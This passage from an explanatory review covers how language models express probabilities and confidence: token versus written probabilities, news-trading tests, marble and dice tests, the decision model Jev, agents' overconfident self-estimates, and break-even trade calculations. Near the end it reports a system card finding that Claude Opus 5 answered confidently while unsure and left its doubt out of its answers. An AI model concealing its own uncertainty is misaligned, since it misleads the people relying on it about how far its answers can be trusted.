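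Many of OpenAI's newer models don't reveal token probabilities, according to Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), a follow-up by the company behind Lovering and colleagues' paper. For gpt-5.1 and gpt-5.2, they are available only with reasoning switched off. A user can instead run the same prompt many times and count the answers, but 100 runs still leave a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. If the model reasons before each answer, the count measures how often its reasoning leads to each option, which is different from the token probability without reasoning.

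With an open-weight model, one can let the model reason and then read the probabilities from its output layer. Li and Wagle did this with Qwen3.5-4B, cutting the reasoning off at a fixed length. Accuracy on JevBench rose from 81.4% without reasoning to 94.8% with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, though the first 256 tokens brought no clear gain because the model spent them restating the task. The option with the highest probability was consistently the one the reasoning had reached, so the probability may reflect what the text has just concluded more than the chance that the conclusion is right.

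### Written and token probabilities on the same news

Chen and colleagues tested whether either kind of confidence helps an investor. Their token-based measure, "inner confidence", is the distance between the probability of "A" and one half:

inner confidence = |p(A) − 0.5|

Here p(A) is the probability of A divided by the total probability of A and B, so the measure runs from 0 (undecided) to 0.5 (certain). They call the written number "declared confidence".

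The first test measured confidence only from token probabilities. GPT-4o labelled 100,000 Reuters articles, each about a single company, as good or bad for its share price. The articles appeared between October 2023 and December 2024, after the model's training data ended. A label counted as right if it matched the direction the share price moved between that day's open and close. In the fifth of articles with the lowest confidence, 51% of labels were right, little better than chance. Accuracy rose steadily with confidence, reaching 64.7% in the top fifth.

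In the second test, Chen and colleagues took news published overnight and traded on it the next day, buying shares with good news and betting against shares with bad news. The model gave both kinds of confidence in the same reply. Every month, they set the cut-off for each kind to the value that would have worked best over the previous three months. They judged the portfolios by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the returns vary.

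| News used for trading | Annual return above a safe investment | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All | 39.6% | 4.24 |
| High inner confidence | 49.6% | 5.15 |
| Low inner confidence | −9.8% | −0.39 |
| High declared confidence | 40.8% | 3.71 |
| Low declared confidence | −3.6% | −0.11 |

Dropping the articles with low inner confidence, about 18% of the total, improved the Sharpe ratio by more than chance would easily explain. Dropping those with low declared confidence lowered it from 4.24 to 3.71, which could be noise. The two measures ranked articles fairly similarly (rank correlation 0.74), so much of the difference may come from the declared numbers clustering on a few values. Investors would be unlikely to earn these returns, because daily trading is expensive and the effect was strongest in small companies whose shares are hard to trade.

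This was a test of ranking, and Chen and colleagues say they weren't testing calibration. Their results still show that it was poor. When they repeated the first test with an extra sentence about whether analysts agreed, the average inner confidence was about 0.48, which means the favoured letter had an average probability of about 98%. In the original test, even the most confident fifth of labels was right less than two thirds of the time. A rule such as "trade when the model is at least 90% sure" would have accepted nearly everything. GPT-4o's token probabilities could rank the news, but an investor would have had to recalibrate them before comparing them with a break-even probability.

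The result doesn't contradict Tian and colleagues' finding in favour of written probabilities, because they measured calibration and compared written probabilities with estimates from repeated attempts, not with token probabilities.

High token probabilities can also be a sign that a model remembers the answer, which matters to anyone testing a model on past trades. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the daily returns of 11 share indices between 2018 and 2023, giving it only the index and the date. Its confidence, measured from token probabilities, averaged above 0.45 when the answer was almost exactly right and around 0.25 when it was less accurate.

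### Prompts whose correct probabilities are known

A trade's outcome shows whether it made money, but not what its true chance of doing so was. Lovering and colleagues avoided this by writing prompts that imply the correct probability. In one, someone reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model has to supply the colour of the marble drawn. The chance of red is 99/197, or 50.3%, but GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%.

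They tested 12 models on 165,000 such marble problems, word problems about subjects such as trees and jobs, and prompts for a random whole number from a range. Their score is the distance between the model's probabilities and the correct ones. When two options share all the probability, the score is about 1.41 times the error in either one, so it is easy to convert to percentage points.

| Marble problems | Score (0 is perfect) | Average error, in percentage points |
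|---|---|---|
| Always 70% on the more numerous colour | 0.15 | 11 |
| Random probabilities | 0.27 | 19 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 28 |
| Always 100% on the more numerous colour | 0.47 | 33 |

No model beat random probabilities here, and a fixed 70% did better than all of them. The models usually erred by putting nearly all the probability on one option. Post-training seems largely responsible. It taught the models to answer with one of the colours in the prompt, but it also made their probabilities much more extreme.

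Irrelevant details, such as the order in which the prompt named the colours, could override the numbers. When the prompt mentioned purple before white, GPT-4o-mini favoured purple in all 100 test problems, including the 50 in which white marbles were more common. With white first, it favoured the more common colour in 99 out of 100. Listing "profit" before "loss" in an investor's prompt could also affect the answer.

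Kensho later tested newer models on 10,000 new examples each and found no clear improvement. gpt-5.2 always favoured the larger number, while gpt-4.1-mini nearly always favoured the first option. Because gpt-5.1 and gpt-5.2 had to answer without reasoning, the rerun doesn't show how either would do after working out the odds.

Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, left the odds out of the prompt and used familiar random processes such as dice, coins and playing cards. They ran each prompt five times on GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek, and another five times with a word such as "fair" added. Both models answered 4 for the die roll every time. GPT-4.1 gave the 4 a token probability of 96%, or 92% when the prompt called the die fair, but the correct probability is 17%. Asking for randomness sometimes increased the error. DeepSeek's average probability for the card it picked rose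 from about 60% to 99% when the prompt asked for a card "uniformly at random", and the card was always the seven of hearts. Yet when Toney-Wails and Wails asked GPT-4.1 in conversation for the chance of the 4 it had just rolled, it correctly answered 1 in 6.

The dice and marble tests compare token probabilities with the odds of a random process, while an ordinary calibration check compares probabilities with actual outcomes. Failing these tests is therefore not evidence that a model's probabilities for its own answers are miscalibrated. "Roll a die" has no right answer, so a probability of 96% on "4" is not an overestimate of the chance of being right. A model can do well on either kind of test and badly on the other. For instance, it could give each face of a die a probability of one sixth and still give its answers to exam questions probabilities that are far too high.

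The fair comparison depends on how the question is worded. If the question about the 197 marbles is "Which colour is more likely?", then "red" is correct and should get a probability near 100%. If the question is "Which colour did Tommy draw?", "red" will be right only about half the time, so 99.7% is far too high.

This confusion is easy to make with questions about trades. Suppose that everything a model has learned points to a 45% chance of profit. Asked "Will this trade make money? A: yes, B: no", it may put 97% on "no" because "no" is the better answer. The 97% then measures how strongly the model favours that answer, not the chance of a loss. This may be part of why GPT-4o gave its preferred letter an average probability of 98% on news that it could barely classify. A written probability for a named event is at least an estimate of the right quantity, as GPT-4.1's "1 in 6" shows, although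 a model can work out the odds of a die far more easily than those of a trade.

### Decision models

A user of a decision model sends a description of the situation, one or more questions, and a list of options for each question, with definitions if needed. The model reads everything once and returns its probabilities, with no reply to parse. It cannot choose an option that isn't on the list. Jev accepts up to 255 options and has three kinds of question: a choice among options, a yes/no question (which TypeSafe calls a "Noul"), and a score on an ordered scale. A program can send many questions about the same situation at once, and the model answers each without using its other answers.

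The public knows little about how Jev works. TypeSafe says it uses a new architecture and a method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, and that Jev is "neither small nor an LLM". It has not released the weights, the architecture, the training data or the rule used to reward the model in training, and it has not published results on public benchmarks. Its own evaluations compare Jev with the average answer of two leading language models, so they measure agreement with those models, not with real outcomes. Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, and most independent tests measured typical response times of about 0.15 to 0.45 seconds.

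Tang and Zheng reviewed the 28 papers about decision models that they found from 19 to 24 September 2026, within days of Jev's release. They wanted to know whether a decision model's way of producing probabilities makes its answers more accurate than ordinary token probabilities do. Of the 27 papers that evaluated a model, 21 cannot be used to answer this because they made no comparison with token probabilities, and it was unclear whether one other did.

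None of the other five papers showed an independent advantage for models that return probabilities directly. In the cleanest comparison, Yu and Yao trained the same model on the same data, once with a dedicated decision layer and once with the ordinary output layer. Accuracy was 76.1% both times. Ren and colleagues got an AUC of 0.972 from a purpose-built decision model and 0.950 from the token probabilities of a matched language model, and the two had the same calibration error after correction. Five papers can't prove that the methods are equivalent, but there is currently no good reason to expect better answers from a model just because it returns probabilities directly.

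*LLM-as-Jev* reports a similar result. Without any extra training, Qwen3.5-4B answered 81.4% of the JevBench questions correctly through its token probabilities, the same share as when it wrote out its answers, and its expected calibration error was 0.057. The best version that Li and Wagle trained for decisions reached 84.0% and 0.050, but a difference of 0.007 in calibration error is too small to be meaningful on 231 questions. Model size mattered much more. The untrained Qwen3-0.6B was right 56.7% of the time with a calibration error of 0.278, which training reduced to about 0.12.

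Jev's calibration varies with the task. Tang and Zheng cite a comparison by Ibrahim and Zaki on labelling texts for social science. Jev's probabilities were better calibrated there than the written confidence of most language models, but worse than that of the best three. Some cheap language models became better calibrated than Jev after a one-number correction. On police crash reports, Rafe and Das found that Jev's probabilities implied that the events in question occurred in 4.8% of cases, while human readers found them in 2.7%.

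In Hengyu Li's simulated population experiments, also in the review, Jev was much better calibrated when the program asked a separate yes/no question about each option and rescaled the answers to add up to 1 than when it asked for a single choice. For example, yes/no answers of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.50 add up to 1.25, so they become 0.24, 0.36 and 0.40. This may be because asking for a choice is asking for the best answer, while asking yes/no about each option is closer to asking how likely it is. However, the result comes from a single workload, and separate scoring was less accurate in *LLM-as-Jev*.

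The names of options can also mislead a decision model. Sun and colleagues swapped the words "yes" and "no" between two definitions, so that "no" stood for what "yes" had meant. Jev's AUC dropped from 0.815 to 0.581, which suggests that the model often followed the word instead of the definition. Neutral names are safer when definitions give the options their meaning.

Jev's rounding to two decimals is too coarse for events that happen less than 1% of the time. In 2.4 million answers in the crash study, the lowest probability was 0.01. For a trade, the rounding matters mainly at the cut-off, because unrounded values of 0.496 and 0.504 would both appear as 0.50. A program that acts "above 0.50" and one that acts "at 0.50 or above" could behave quite differently on forecasts whose highest value is exactly 50%. Jev's answers to identical requests can also differ. In one study that sent each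 request twice, 4 of 510 answers changed.

### What a single pass misses

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Can't Jev Decide?*, looked for decisions that a model gets wrong when it answers without writing out any steps. They built logs in which people join and leave projects, then asked Jev about them. Jev was always right about what happened to a person on a given day, even in logs of 20,000 tokens. When asked which projects the person belonged to at the end, after 16 changes, it was right only 53% to 80% of the time, depending on the length of the log. Jev made no mistakes once the researchers removed the entries about other people, so those entries caused the errors.

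Jev's probabilities reflected its risk of making these errors. On the questions about final membership, its expected calibration error was 0.03, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.83. With 16 changes, it assigned the correct option an average probability of about 0.5. Probabilities near one half can therefore be well calibrated even when the text contains the answer, because the model can't put it together in one pass.

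Jev's confidence stopped signalling its errors when the mistake was in the input. Yang and colleagues added a one-line summary of the person's projects that left out the latest change. Jev usually followed the summary even though the log contradicted it, and the AUC of its confidence fell to 0.53. In logs with only two changes, the AUC was 0.26, so Jev tended to be more confident when it was wrong. A trading program that gives a model yesterday's position as today's could likewise get a confident error.

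Giving Jev the option to hand questions to a stronger model hardly helped. Of 738 questions from existing benchmarks, it got 40 wrong, and it chose the option for only three of those. Handing off the same number of questions, but picking those where Jev's confidence was lowest, worked better and left the remaining answers more accurate.

Reading a language model's token probabilities with reasoning switched off has much the same limit as using a decision model such as Jev. On logs of up to 8,000 tokens with at least two changes, Jev was right 84% of the time, and the language model Qwen3.8-27B, read through its token probabilities, was right 77% of the time. When Qwen wrote out its reasoning first, it was right 96% of the time. It also recognised 95% of the outdated summaries, compared with 74% without reasoning.

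### Choosing a readout for a decision

A written probability suits decisions that take several steps of reasoning, such as weighing a company's debts against its expected sales, because the model can work through them before giving a number. It is also the only one of the three methods that every chat model offers. Its main drawback is coarseness. If a trade breaks even at 55%, a model that mostly writes 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7 gives little information about trades close to that threshold. Averaging several runs per trade reduces both the coarseness and the noise.

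Token probabilities are better for ranking many similar cases when the answer doesn't need much reasoning. They vary smoothly, which makes it easy to choose a cut-off that keeps, say, the best tenth of trades. A record of outcomes can also be used to convert them into usable probabilities. Without such a record, comparing them with a break-even probability is risky, as GPT-4o's 98% shows. The prompt should stay fixed, because a new wording or order may invalidate an earlier calibration check.

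The main advantages of a decision model are speed, price and convenience. They matter when a program makes thousands of small decisions, and the low price also makes it affordable to ask a question in several forms and compare the results. Ordinary software should first do any arithmetic and update the facts, since the model won't reliably do either. Jev's users depend on a hosted service whose workings are secret, so a calibration check holds only for the version tested.

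If a model's token probabilities are available, a user doesn't have to choose in advance between them and written numbers. The prompt that Chen and colleagues used yields both in the same reply, so the user can save both and score them against the same outcomes.

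## How well models predict their own success

When asked for their chance of completing a task, AI agents usually give too high a number. The most thorough evidence comes from Barkan and colleagues, whose contract test was one of three experiments on programming. In the other two, models predicted their success before a single short task and at every step of a long one.

### Before the work starts

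In the simplest experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave 1,140 Python problems from BigCodeBench, a public programming test, to models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, the newest being GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They told each model not to solve the problem yet, warned that a later failure would be a very costly mistake, and asked for the percentage chance that it would solve the problem correctly in one attempt. They requested the program itself in a separate prompt. They switched off reasoning in the models that have it, because otherwise a model could solve the problem before giving its estimate.

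Every model overestimated its success rate despite the warning, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the problems they could solve from those they couldn't. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed to make this distinction better, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. Several Llama and GPT models also had a higher AUC than most of the Claude models, so models that were better at programming weren't necessarily better at telling which problems they could solve.

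### Contracts that cost money to fail

The second experiment offered each model nine of the contracts described earlier, one after another, with $1 to gain or lose on each. The previous contracts, programs and results stayed in the prompt. The instructions told the model to treat any contract it had accepted and failed as a sign of overconfidence.

Barkan and colleagues designed their test so that each contract had a 50% chance of being solvable, whatever came before it. They collected 271 problems that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, then built a nine-problem sequence for each of the 512 possible patterns of solvable and unsolvable problems. On average, a model that accepted every contract would break even, and one with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract. Leaving out problems that only some models solved made the choice more clear-cut than in most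 real work.

Experience helped some models much more than others. GPT 4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, accepting about half the contracts from the fifth onwards, and its profits rose. Its AUC did not improve, but it could already rank contracts better than chance, so it benefited from declining those with lower estimates. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also became much more profitable, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

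No model fully corrected its overconfidence. Even on the ninth contract, every model's average stated chance of success was above 50%. One limit on learning was that models got no feedback on contracts they declined. The record of a program that never trades has the same gap.

### How sound choices can lose money

Barkan and colleagues also used the contracts to test whether the models acted on their own estimates. For each level of accumulated profit, they found the cut-off in the stated chance of success that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all the decisions.

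A cut-off also reveals how a model weighs gains against losses. Let u(w) be the value a decision-maker places on having made a total profit of w dollars. If its cut-off at that point is p, then accepting and declining are equally attractive when the chance of success is exactly p:

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Barkan and colleagues set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 and calculated the other values one at a time. With a cut-off of 60% at zero profit, for example, 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) = −1.5, and losing a dollar counts one and a half times as much as gaining one. For every model, the calculated value rose with profit, as it should. The models were also averse to risk, so they accepted only at better than even odds.

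They conclude that the decisions were approximately rational given the models' own estimates. The format may have contributed to this result, because each model wrote its estimate and then its decision on the same line. A model that makes the decision in a separate conversation might be less consistent.

Consistent decisions can still lose money if the estimates are too high. In the software tests by Kaddour and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success at 99% on average before starting work, but it solved only 22 of the 100 tasks. Under the contract stakes, its estimates would imply an expected profit of $98 from accepting all 100 tasks, but it would gain $22 and lose $78, for a net loss of $56. A stricter cut-off would hardly help when nearly all the estimates are close to 100%.

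Risk aversion can partly compensate for inflated estimates. If a model accepts only contracts it gives more than a 70% chance of success, and most of its estimates lie between 65% and 80%, lowering every estimate by 10 points makes it decline most contracts. This is how Sonnet 3.5 could become far more selective while its average estimate fell only a little.

### Estimates during a long task

In the third experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude configurations worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent repairs a reported bug in a real software project. Each could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and after every call it estimated the chance that the repair would succeed. The models were told that accurate estimates mattered more than finishing the task. Each model gave a final estimate after submitting its work.

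Most of the models' estimates did not improve as they worked, contrary to what Barkan and colleagues expected. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT 4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. Only four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUC after submission than after the first tool call. The Sonnet models' AUC rose early and then fell below its starting point. Their estimates rose quickly on tasks they eventually solved, but also drifted upwards on tasks they eventually failed. Models with reasoning switched on did no better than the others.

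Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite drift on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repair tasks. They asked models to estimate their chance of success after a quarter, half and three quarters of the steps.

| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate at 25% | Estimate at 50% | Estimate at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% |

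The average estimates fell almost as much on successful attempts as on failed ones, so the decline did little to distinguish them. At the last checkpoint, the AUC was close to chance for GPT-5.2-Codex (0.53) and Opus 4.5 (0.52), but higher for Gemini (0.64). An average estimate below one half can still be too high. GPT-5.2-Codex's 47% was 12 points above its success rate, while Opus 4.5 went from overconfident to underconfident, ending 10 points too low.

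The two studies differ in ways that might explain the opposite trends. They used different tasks and mostly different models. Kaddour and colleagues also had a second copy of the model make the prediction from the record of the work so far, whereas Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work.

More information can make a prediction worse. All three of Kaddour and colleagues' models had a slightly higher AUC when predicting before the work than when reviewing the finished code, for example 0.64 against 0.55 for Opus 4.5, although differences of this size could be chance. In one task, the model initially estimated a 45% chance of success because it lacked the exact name of a setting it would need. After reviewing a plausible-looking patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

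Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by about 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, which improved the average but did not help identify the failures. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on successes and 18 on failures, and Opus 4.5's fell by 8 and 16. A larger sample would be needed to confirm that these two models became better at spotting bad patches.

### Harder questions, larger errors

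The size of the error varies so much between tests partly because some tests are harder than others. In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models five existing sets of questions and a new one. On the multiple-choice questions, the models reasoned first and then wrote a probability for every option. The researchers rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1 and took the preferred option's probability as the model's confidence.

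Across all the sets, the models' average confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from law school admission tests, where they got 58.6% right. That set had only 86 puzzles, because the researchers kept only those for which every model gave a usable answer. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which were much easier, every model except the small Llama-3.1-8B was underconfident.

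The new set, LifeEval, makes difficulty adjustable. A model learns a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, guesses the age at death, and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The correct probability comes from official US life tables. For a guess of g years and a margin of r years, it is

correct probability = Σ S(i) × q(i), summed over ages i from g − r to g + r

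where S(i) is the chance that the person lives to age i, and q(i) is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. Each stated probability therefore has a correct value to compare it with, and there's no need to wait for anyone to die.

With a margin of one year, the models stated an average chance of 34.2%, but the correct average was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% and the correct average was 92.0%. Their confidence rose as the task got easier, but not enough. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and people show it too. It can arise simply because confidence is noisy and changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

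A straight line through those two pairs of averages would turn a true chance of 45% into a stated chance of about 54%, and stated and true chances would match at about 66%. A model with this common error would therefore tend to state a chance above one half for a trade whose true chance of success is 45%. The line comes from a single kind of question and an average over 11 models, so it's no basis for correcting other forecasts.

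Models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. On LifeEval, Claude Haiku 3 gave its guesses a 79.8% chance of being close enough when the correct figure was 53.0%, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave 49.8% when the correct figure was 54.0%. The five reasoning models averaged 53.5% against a correct 54.2%, and their individual estimates followed the correct probabilities closely (a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other models). Reasoning gave no such benefit on Barkan and colleagues' software repair tasks, probably because a model can work out the odds of dying at a certain age from known statistics, but no such statistics exist for whether its own repair will work.

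### Rating a skill and scoring a case

Two trades that look identical beforehand can end differently, as can two lifespans. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) studied forecasts of such uncertain outcomes on 316 yes/no tasks from 31 tables of data, on subjects such as flight delays, income and diabetes. They gave each model one row at a time, such as the details of a flight, with no training examples from the table, and took the chance of the outcome from the model's token probabilities.

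The researchers also described each table's main task to the models and asked them to predict their performance as an AUC, a rating from 1 to 5, or a rating from 0 to 1. For the three smaller models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, these ratings were uncorrelated with actual performance. GPT-4o's ratings were somewhat informative, but less so than the forecasts themselves.

The most useful warning sign was forecasts that varied little. Across the 31 main tasks, the standard deviation of a model's forecasts accounted for about 60% of the variation in AUC for GPT-4o, but only 27% for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o-mini's AUC averaged 0.72 over all 316 tasks and 0.84 on those where the standard deviation of its forecasts was at least 0.4. Calculating the standard deviation requires no outcomes, so it can be checked before using a model.

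The 100 trade forecasts do badly on this test because they all lie between 42% and 50%, so their standard deviation can't exceed 0.04. This gives reason to doubt that the model can tell good trades from bad ones. But a well-informed model would also give similar forecasts if the trades were nearly unpredictable, so the small spread doesn't show whether a better forecaster could tell them apart.

Forecasts nearer 0 or 1 tended to be right more often, even on tasks where nearly all the forecasts were too high or nearly all were too low. The effect was strongest where the model predicted well. On the best tasks, a forecast's distance from one half separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of nearly 0.9, but on the worst it did no better than chance. If the trading model has some skill, its "no" at 42% is probably more reliable than its "no" at 49%.

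A model's performance on one question was a weak guide to its performance on another question about the same data. Only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's AUC was between tables, and the rest was between questions about the same table. An investor who has checked that a model can predict whether a company will beat its earnings forecast therefore knows little about whether it can predict the share price.

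Self-ratings may work better for individual questions than for whole subjects. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), models rated the effort each question required and their ability to answer it. For most models, these ratings predicted failure better than the models' stated confidence did, especially on hard questions. An effort rating isn't a probability, though, and converting it into one requires data on past outcomes.

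### What other agents' results add

Models can predict success rates far more accurately when they have results to compare with. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) used three published tests of how well AI agents find and exploit security flaws. They hid one agent's success rate, showed a model the other agents' rates with descriptions of the agents and tasks, and asked it to estimate the missing number. Five copies of the model answered independently, each in the role of a different kind of expert, and the estimate was the average of their answers.

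The table gives the average distance between estimated and actual success rates, in percentage points.

| Estimate | BountyBench | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the other results | 12.3 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

The expected calibration error of these two models was lower still, between 1.6 and 4.1 points. A typical estimate could be off by more than that, because overestimates and underestimates in the same group cancel out.

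To find out which information mattered, Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and tests but kept the numbers. The correlation between estimated and actual rates fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on Cybench and from 0.92 to −0.40 on CyberGym. Guessing near the average of the remaining results can produce a negative correlation, because that average is slightly lower when the hidden result is a strong agent's. Restoring the agents' names brought back most of the accuracy, while describing the test without naming the agents hardly helped.

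The names seem to let a model use what it has read about which agents are stronger, and the supplied results seem to show it how much that strength raises scores on this particular test. If a slightly weaker agent solved 20% of the tasks and a slightly stronger one solved 30%, then 25% is a sensible estimate for the agent between them. A model asked about its own chances on an unfamiliar task has no such results to compare against. The method works less well at the ends of the range of supplied results, and the largest calibration gap on CyberGym came where the hidden agent had outperformed every agent shown.

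Self-knowledge appears to add little to models' predictions of their own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict how they would behave in tests of traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them. Frontier models' predictions were no worse when the question was reworded so that it didn't refer to the model itself. Their predictions also matched smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. The models seem to have been using general knowledge of how AI assistants behave.

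Models can favour their own work, but this isn't the main cause of their overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. In tests by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than another model's, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT-5.2-Codex's patches 19 points higher than its own. The estimates were too high whichever model wrote the patches and whichever rated them.

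Lorenz and Fritz's method could supply an accurate average success rate, but like the flat forecaster's 40%, that number wouldn't help anyone choose between tasks. Giving a model its own record doesn't fully correct its forecasts either, since Barkan and colleagues' models remained overconfident after several contracts, though they saw at most eight earlier results.

### Tests of newer models

Overconfidence persists in models that can do research mathematics. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). The model thought it had at least an even chance of settling each one, and it gave a probability for each. Copies of the model then worked on the problems for nearly three weeks. The researchers excluded 13 problems, mainly because someone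 had already solved them or the statement was faulty. Of the other 87, the model proved or disproved nine.

| Stated chance | Problems | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The model solved nine of 87 open conjectures, or 10%, but its average forecast was 62%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that comes from always stating 50%. The forecasts were still useful for ranking the problems, with an AUC of 0.71. The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance of success, and five of the other 70.

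Choosing problems for their high estimates probably enlarged the gap, because it favours problems whose estimates happen to be too high. The error might be smaller for problems that someone else had picked. This selection also excluded every estimate below 50%, so the study can't show whether the model would have been calibrated there.

Small models have a similar bias on more ordinary work. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested agents that complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description, then made 32 attempts to give a much better measure of the true chance than a single attempt would. On the easier of two benchmarks, the estimates were too high by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, by 22 for Tmax-9B and by 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder benchmark, the gaps were 15,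 24 and 41 points. All three models lowered their estimates for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell, which is consistent with the hard-easy effect.

A model's estimate of its own chance of success may depend little on its ability. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

Stated confidence can also fail to rank answers by how likely they are to be correct. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of six frontier models, the confidence of five models was either uninformative about correctness or inversely related to it. Average confidence differed greatly and consistently between models, so a confidence score was better evidence of which model had answered than of whether the answer was right.

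Developers' documents contain little evidence of this kind, but Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports a surprising number of cases in which the model answered confidently although it was unsure. This differs from not knowing its limits, because the model had some signal of doubt and left it out of the answer.

### How unusual low estimates are

None of these studies describes a model whose estimates of its own success never exceeded one half, although Khaitan and colleagues' selection rule meant their study could not have found one. Across all the models and methods Kaddour and colleagues tested, the errors leaned toward overconfidence. Of the estimates for failed attempts, 62% were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 30%.

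Models are sometimes underconfident, especially on easy questions. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 answered 97% of a set of simple maths problems correctly but stated an average confidence of 84%. Some of its scores were 50% or lower, and they saw no obvious pattern in which answers received them. When they changed the prompt to also ask for an explanation of the confidence score, the scores of 50% or lower disappeared and the average rose to 90%, with no loss of accuracy, although o3 never gave the explanations. At least some of its low scores therefore depended on the wording of the prompt rather than the difficulty of the problem.

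The same model was overconfident on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Its confidence averaged 55%, but only 20% of its answers were right. Its calibration error was 34%, only slightly better than the 36% that Han and colleagues got by replacing its confidence scores with random numbers.

A model can also simply report the odds of a random guess. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 four-option questions. Fifty were effectively unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The stronger models usually stated 25% on these but guessed right considerably more often. The prompt identified 25 as the score for a random guess, which may have encouraged the habit, and the researchers also recorded 25% whenever a model refused to answer. On a yes/no question, the same habit would produce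 forecasts of 50%.

Mild underconfidence needn't make a model's forecasts bad. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question in ConfidenceBench, yet it shared the best Brier score, 0.103, with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range of probabilities and gave higher ones to the answers it got right. A model whose forecasts all fall between 42% and 50% can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones as widely.

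The average overconfidence in these tests is a poor guide to the error of a model that never goes above one half, because most of the tested models behave differently. Reading its stated 45% as a true chance of 30% would therefore be a mistake. Most of the tests also concern a model's ability to do a task, whereas a trade's success depends mainly on the market. In the Nasdaq-100 test, Jev's forecasts stayed close to one half even though its ability to carry out the work was not in question.

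## What chance of success is enough to act, and whether models act on the chance they state

A 45% chance of profit is enough for some trades and too low for others, because the decision also depends on how much the trade could gain or lose. The threshold is the break-even probability, the chance of success at which acting and not acting have the same expected value.

### Deriving the break-even probability

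Suppose an action gains g if it succeeds, loses l if it fails, and costs c either way, as a trading fee does. If the chance of success is p, the expected value of acting is

p × g − (1 − p) × l − c

Not acting is worth zero, so acting is better when this expression is positive. Collecting the terms in p gives the rule: act when

p > (l + c) / (g + l)

The table applies the rule to a stated chance of 45%, with all amounts per dollar risked.

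| Case | g | l | c | Break-even probability | Expected value at 45% | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal stakes, no cost | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.10 | Decline |
| Equal stakes, with a cost | 1 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.52 | −0.14 | Decline |
| Gain twice the loss | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | +0.35 | Act |

In the last case the trade earns 35 cents on average for each dollar risked, even though it loses money more often than not.

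Whether to make the 100 trades with forecasts between 42% and 50% depends on the payoffs. An investor who trusts the forecasts should make none of these trades if gains and losses are equal and there is a fee, but all of them if gains are twice the losses. The common rule "trade above 50%" is right only when gains and losses are equal and trading is free.

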